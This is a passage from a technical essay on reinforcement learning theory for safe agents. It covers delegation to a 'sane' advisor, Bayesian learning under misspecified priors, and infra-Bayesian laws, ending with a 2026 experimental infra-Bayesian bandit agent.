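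The critic answered that the AI may also have changed the world in ways the advisor doesn't understand, for example by starting to build a nuclear reactor. The AI could first explain the reactor in the diary, but this would just be transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but thought it an advantage that transparency would follow from the framework and wouldn't need a separate technique. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so an agent restricted to actions the advisor might take wouldn't either.

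This reply gives the agent a reason to write explanations, but doesn't ensure that the advisor can recognise a wrong one. The first condition of ε-sanity applies in every state, including states where the diary contains a convincing mistake. Kosoy hoped to analyse the idea formally, but the published theorem doesn't include a diary.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* partly allows for an unreliable advisor. It derives a regret bound, under further conditions, even when there are "corrupt" states in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal can be trusted. The paper concedes that its requirement on the advisor is unrealistic for humans. It also notes that if the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, the theory is unsuitable for one of its intended uses, namely having an AI help prevent catastrophes.

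An advisor who acts may be preferable to one who only supervises. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor watching an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. We might still trust the same mentor never to carry out that sequence, because it is too complicated to stumble upon. All four approaches in the table rely on what the advisor would do.

*Learning When Not to Learn* raises a separate objection, that giving each AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as more systems come into use. It lets the agent abstain instead, but this requires assuming that doing nothing is always safe and that the agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations.

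### When the advisor errs

Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover an advisor who breaks either condition, but we can work out from the algorithm what would happen. Suppose the machine's advisor accidentally presses the wrong button once in every 10,000 steps. Ten delegations would then carry a total risk of disaster of about 0.1 per cent, and 10,000 would carry a risk of about 63 per cent. Since the bound on the number of delegations grows with the agent's patience, a fixed error rate could be more dangerous for more patient agents.

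The result is worse if the hypotheses include these accidents, because describing the advisor more accurately removes the protection completely. The agent treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it, however small. Under both hypotheses, the advisor now has some chance of pressing either button, so the agent treats both as safe. It presses the one recommended by its first draw and breaks the machine half the time.

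One could instead allow an action only if the advisor takes it with a probability above some minimum, such as 0.01, under every surviving hypothesis. In this example the agent would delegate again, and the advisor would press the wrong button first in only about one lifetime in a thousand. A general guarantee would need a clear gap between how often the advisor makes fatal mistakes and how often it acts optimally, and Kosoy's proof would have to change to allow for the remaining risk.

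The other approaches also leave the agent exposed to the mentor's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem excludes events that the mentor causes, and once an event has happened, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. In the work on asking for help, performing almost as well as the mentor is of little use if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

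An advisor can also be too cautious. If the advisor always lets the machine idle, the first condition holds but the second fails. Neither button ever passes the check, so the agent delegates forever, learns nothing and has a regret of 0.8. An advisor who presses the good button once in 1,000 steps satisfies the second condition for a small enough ε, but the agent needs 1,000 delegations on average. At γ = 0.9999, its regret is about 0.07, a hundred times as high as with the original advisor.

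The two conditions can conflict when the advisor is a person. Someone who doesn't understand a nuclear reactor can stay safe by leaving the controls alone, but an agent can't learn how to run the reactor from that person.

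## What happens when none of the candidates is true?

The guarantees for Bayesian learners so far all assume that the true environment is among the agent's candidates. If it isn't, the agent can become almost certain of a false candidate and lose reward at every step, even if it is very patient and no mistake is permanent.

It is a strong assumption that a finite list contains the true environment. If a lever pays out with probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.5 under the other, the assumption fails when the true probability is 0.7. A finer list would fix that case, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that no manageable list contains an exact description of the physical world. An exact Markov model of the world would have an astronomical number of states, and simulating it would take far more computing power than the agent has. *Performance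 guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds that an agent cannot store a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself or another equally complex agent.

### Settling on the closest candidate

The relative entropy of the truth from a candidate measures how badly the candidate predicts. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of

ln(true probability of the outcome / the candidate's probability of it).

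The relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to a candidate is 0 only if the two distributions agree. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then by the law of large numbers the log odds between two candidates change at an average rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies. If one candidate has a smaller relative entropy than all the others, its posterior probability therefore tends to 1, even though it is false.

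*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first study of this behaviour, in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a version for much larger classes. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that the general result needs more than the usual assumptions. For a finite list, finite relative entropies and a strictly closest candidate are enough.

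If two candidates tie for closest to the truth, the posterior never settles on either. Suppose a lever's true payout rate is 0.5 and the candidates are 0.4 and 0.6. Each payout multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the odds keep shifting between the two candidates. After 1,000 pulls, the agent gives one candidate odds of more than 100,000 to one in about a third of runs.

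An agent that plans with the closest candidate can also choose the wrong action. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and the second pays out with probability 0.6 under every candidate. At each step, the agent sees whether the first lever would have paid out and whether a light is on, regardless of which lever it pulls. The light doesn't affect reward.

| | Light is on | First lever pays | Relative entropy of the truth | Better lever |
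|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | First |
| Candidate P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 | Second |
| Candidate Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.37 | First |

Q describes the levers exactly, but P is closer to the true environment overall because it describes the light correctly. On a typical run, the odds of Q against P shrink by about 16 per cent per step, so after 100 steps they are around one in 40 million. The agent then pulls the second lever forever and loses 0.2 per step. More exploration wouldn't help, because the agent already sees everything. Bayes' rule favours candidates that predict all the observations well, whether or not those observations matter for reward. Ignoring the light would solve the problem here, but a designer would have to know in advance which observations to ignore.

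The loss is small if the closest candidate is close to the truth. In a bandit, if a candidate's expected reward for each lever is within d of the true value, pulling the lever that is best under that candidate loses at most 2d per pull on average. Appel and Kosoy describe a line of work with similar regret bounds, which include a term proportional to the distance between the true environment and the class. They object that such bounds typically require a good approximation in every state, while realistic models tend to be accurate only in some regions.

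### When the agent chooses its own data

In the last example, the agent's actions didn't affect what it saw. Usually they do, and then the closest candidate can change with the agent's behaviour. Suppose there are three levers and two candidates, D and E.

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Candidate D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Candidate E | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

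When the agent considers D more likely, it pulls lever 1, and the lower-than-expected rewards shift its posterior towards E. It then pulls lever 2, and the results shift the posterior back towards D. Under any posterior, at least one of these two levers has an expected reward of 0.65 or more, while lever 3 offers only 0.6 and no information. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never pulls lever 3. It earns 0.5 per step and has a regret of 0.1 for every γ and every positive prior on D and E.

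D and E are both bandits, so they form a learnable class, and the true environment is an ordinary bandit too. When the true environment is one of the candidates, the agent at least learns to predict the results of its own policy. Here it is not, and the agent overestimates the reward from every pull by at least 0.15.

### A regular sequence that no bandit produces

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of a policy that has low regret on every environment in a broad class but doesn't behave sensibly outside it. A good lever always gives a reward of 1 and a bad lever always gives 0. At each step the agent also sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on reward. The policy pulls the bad lever as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and pulls the good lever forever after the first deviation.

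If the true environment is a bandit, this pattern soon breaks. In the worst case, as γ approaches 1, each observation continues the pattern with probability 1/2, so the regret is

(1 − γ) × (1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2).

This is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999, so the policy learns the class of all bandits. But in an environment that alternates, the agent pulls the bad lever forever and its regret is 1.

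Adding a little noise to the alternating sequence doesn't prevent the failure, because a similar policy can fail even when the pattern is occasionally broken and still have vanishing regret on bandits. The failure matters in practice because an alternating sequence could easily occur in the world, even though it is very unlikely under every bandit. A policy that failed only on some arbitrary random string would be harmless, because that string is unlikely to occur.

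No one would design this policy, and the exposition calls the example contrived. But the example shows that a regret bound on the class doesn't rule out such behaviour. It doesn't count against Bayes-optimal policies, which always pull the good lever here. More generally, suppose the observations don't depend on the agent's actions under any candidate, and at least one candidate gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Then a Bayes-optimal agent never takes an action if some other action would earn more whatever the observation.

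### False promises

Bayes-optimality gives less protection if the agent assigns some probability to its actions affecting what it observes. In the exposition's second construction, the reward at each step is 1, minus 1/11 if the agent pulls the bad lever and minus 10/11 if it observes a 1. The observations don't actually depend on the agent's actions, so it should always pull the good lever.

The observations start to spell out a Morse code message that promises 1,000 observations of 0 if the agent pulls the bad lever until step 1,000. The agent complies, but the reward doesn't come. A new message apologises and promises 10,000 good observations if the agent complies until step 10,000, and so on.

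Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for each n, it has a candidate in which messages appear until step 10ⁿ and the promise is then kept, and that such messages are very unlikely under all its other candidates. After each broken promise, the candidate with the next promise becomes the most probable. At step t, the agent gives up one unit of reward (1/11) by complying and gets ten units about 9t steps later with a probability of at least 1/2. Complying is worthwhile as long as 5 × γ^(9t) exceeds 1, which holds until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ).

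The agent therefore pulls the bad lever for roughly the first 18 per cent of its expected lifetime, however patient it is. The exposition also calls this most of its life, which the estimate doesn't support. The normalised regret is only about 0.015, because each pull of the bad lever loses so little reward, but it doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1. The class is still learnable, because none of the candidates contains a trap. Each candidate's prediction concerns a fixed number of steps, which becomes negligible for a patient enough agent.

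This failure needs a contrived prior and an infinite list of candidates. With a finite list, each failed prediction would rule out a candidate, and the time lost to these failures would become negligible as γ approached 1. The example with D and E works with just two candidates and any positive prior.

It isn't clear whether a natural prior would avoid the false promises. The exposition cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting sequences that uses a prior like AIXI's. If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the others follow any pattern, even an uncomputable one, a normalised version of this method still learns to predict the zeros. The exposition reports that it is an open question whether the method also learns the pattern when those bits are 0 only 80 per cent of the time. Both cases concern prediction, whereas the prospect of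 large future rewards may also influence an agent that chooses actions.

### Adding more candidates

An obvious fix for all these examples is to add more candidates to the list. Adding the true bandit would let the agent whose candidates are D and E learn to pull lever 3 if it is patient enough. A simple POMDP produces the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns all finite communicating POMDPs can't fail on that sequence.

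But a larger class can still leave out simple environments. The exposition's next example is a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, meaning one not divisible by any square greater than 1, and a 0 elsewhere. The rule is simple, but the sequence is extremely unlikely under every finite-state POMDP, so a policy can learn that whole class and still fail on this sequence. A longer list of candidates can also take longer to learn, and it makes planning harder. Adding a candidate can do harm too. In the safe-lever example, giving some probability to a permanent disaster stopped the agent from ever testing the risky lever.

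Another approach allows the environment to change arbitrarily between episodes. Appel and Kosoy note that this often makes learning in MDPs intractable and still requires the environment to have a simple description within each episode.

### Describing only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism replaces complete descriptions of the environment with partial ones. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which launched the approach in 2020, presents it as a way to deal with priors that leave out the truth. The exposition calls these partial hypotheses laws. A self-driving car's law could give precise probabilities for the car's own movements but only a range of possibilities for what other drivers will do.

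In the version that Appel and Kosoy study, a law assigns to each action a closed convex set of probability distributions over observations. At each step, the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an action is its lowest expected reward over the set. The agent's regret under a law is

the highest guaranteed value of any action − the agent's average expected reward,

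taken in the worst environment that obeys the law. If every set contains a single distribution, the law is an ordinary bandit and this is ordinary regret.

A law is true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several laws can be true at once. In the example with the light, the law "the first lever pays out with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.6, and the light may do anything" is true, although neither P nor Q is. This law guarantees a value of 0.8, so an agent with low regret under it must nearly always pull the first lever. In the example with D and E, a law that fixes only lever 3 at 0.6 guarantees 0.6, which is more than the Bayes-optimal agent's 0.5.

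The agent can still have a prior over laws. It maximises the prior-weighted average of its worst-case value under each law. The earlier theorem still holds, with the same proof. If a countable class of laws is learnable, the optimal policies for any prior that gives every law positive probability learn it. The exposition proves that every countable class of set-valued bandits is learnable. It also reports a theorem by Kosoy that extends this to finite-state POMDPs with set-valued transitions, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the law.

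Low regret also limits how badly the agent can do in an environment that isn't hostile. Appel and Kosoy point out that the agent's average reward will be close to or above the highest value that any true law in the class guarantees.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves finite-time upper bounds on regret for certain classes of bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and lower bounds for some special cases. For set-valued MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy bound total regret by order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms, so average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√T. This bound relies on episodes, so it doesn't cover one continuous run without them, and their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

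Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps. An ordinary environment is also a law, so the two-button problem without a meter remains unlearnable.

### What a worst-case guarantee permits

A partial law can rule out a failure without describing the whole pattern. Take the square-free sequence with the same costs as in the Morse-code example. One true law is that the observation is 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. This law leaves the other observations unrestricted, so at worst two thirds of all observations are 1, and always pulling the good lever earns at least 1 − (2/3) × 10/11 = 0.39 per step. About 61 per cent of the observations in the square-free sequence are 1, so an agent that pulls the bad lever earns only 0.36 per step. That is less than the law guarantees, so a policy that learns this law can't fail in that way.

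The protection disappears if the law constrains the observations too little. Suppose the agent's laws are all set-valued bandits, and it again pulls the bad lever while the observations alternate between 0 and 1. It earns 1 − 5/11 − 1/11 = 0.45 per step. A law loose enough to allow a long alternating sequence also allows an almost unbroken run of 1s, under which even the good lever earns only about 0.09. The agent earns much more than its guarantee, so the 1/11 it loses per step doesn't count as regret. The exposition concludes that this policy has low regret under every law in the class. It adds that an infra-Bayes-optimal agent with a contrived prior might also fall for the Morse-code promises.

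In the exposition's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then it stops raining and the agent finds a coin, and none of its laws can explain so much good luck. Since the agent is already doing better than the worst case, its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

In the comments, Kosoy replied that an agent would touch the stove only to explore, which any learner must sometimes do. The author answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and found it strange that good weather could cancel what it had learned. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't rule this out. She proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added, but withdrew it because two laws can both be true without sharing such a policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough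 prior may have to touch the stove occasionally.

Another idea was to add laws that bound the average loss from everything except the stove. But a bound over any fixed number of steps fails if good and bad runs keep getting longer, and a bound over the whole discounted lifetime would make the law depend on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without states, such as bandits. The agent stores each hypothesis as a set of "a-measures", each consisting of a probability distribution, a weight λ and a constant b. The value of a policy is the lowest value of

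λ × (expected reward) + b

over the set. After each observation, the agent adds to b the expected reward from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, and then rescales the set. This prevents an agent that assumes the worst from abandoning a plan it had good reason to choose before the observation. With a single a-measure containing an ordinary prior, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four test bandits.

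In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the first lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, even if the first keeps giving rewards more often. This guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Compared with pulling the better lever, it loses at most 0.3 per step, when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first lever is better can lose 0.5. But the researchers chose that prior for illustration, and they note that a uniform prior would also favour the second lever. The experiment therefore shows that the Bayesian agent's performance depends on its prior, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian agent must do worse.

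They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing 1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent made the better choice both above and below this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested planning rather than learning.

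The "trap bandit" is the most informative experiment. One lever pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is better. In some worlds, called risky, the better lever also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats both kinds of world as possible and assumes the worse. The table gives the results for agents that always choose the action they rate highest, with regret in units of one ordinary payout.

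| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the dangerous lever has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. Each pull of that lever then loses 9.6 on average, so the median infra-Bayesian agent in the mostly risky setting pulled it only once. In the mostly safe setting, the median agent pulled the lower-reward lever 99 times out of 100. With these numbers, avoiding the higher-reward lever is worthwhile if the probability of a risky world is above about 4 per cent. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it in both settings, which is right when 99 per cent of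 worlds are risky and wrong when 1 per cent are. It also doesn't discover that a world is safe, because the lower-reward lever behaves the same way in both kinds of world. With the wrong prior, posterior sampling had a median regret of 595.2, about as bad as the other Bayesian agent.

The Bayesian agent's list contained both kinds of world, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad prior rather than what happens when the true environment is missing from the list. The dangerous lever also doesn't lead to a trap in the sense used for MDPs, because the agent can carry on as before after a catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. They leave problems with several steps, continuous states and large sets of hypotheses for future work.

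### Is there a suitable set of laws?

The exposition, whose author spent several months studying the theory, calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. An agent would need laws detailed enough to account for most of the good things that happen to it, yet few and simple enough for it to store and use. The author doubts that theory alone can show whether a realistic set of laws meets both conditions.

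Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich but manageable prior exists. Her evidence is that fairly simple deep learning algorithms work well in many different domains, and she expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably in the form of such a prior. This success suggests that the world has regularities a limited learner can use, but it doesn't show that those regularities can be written as laws whose worst cases are good enough to be worth guaranteeing.
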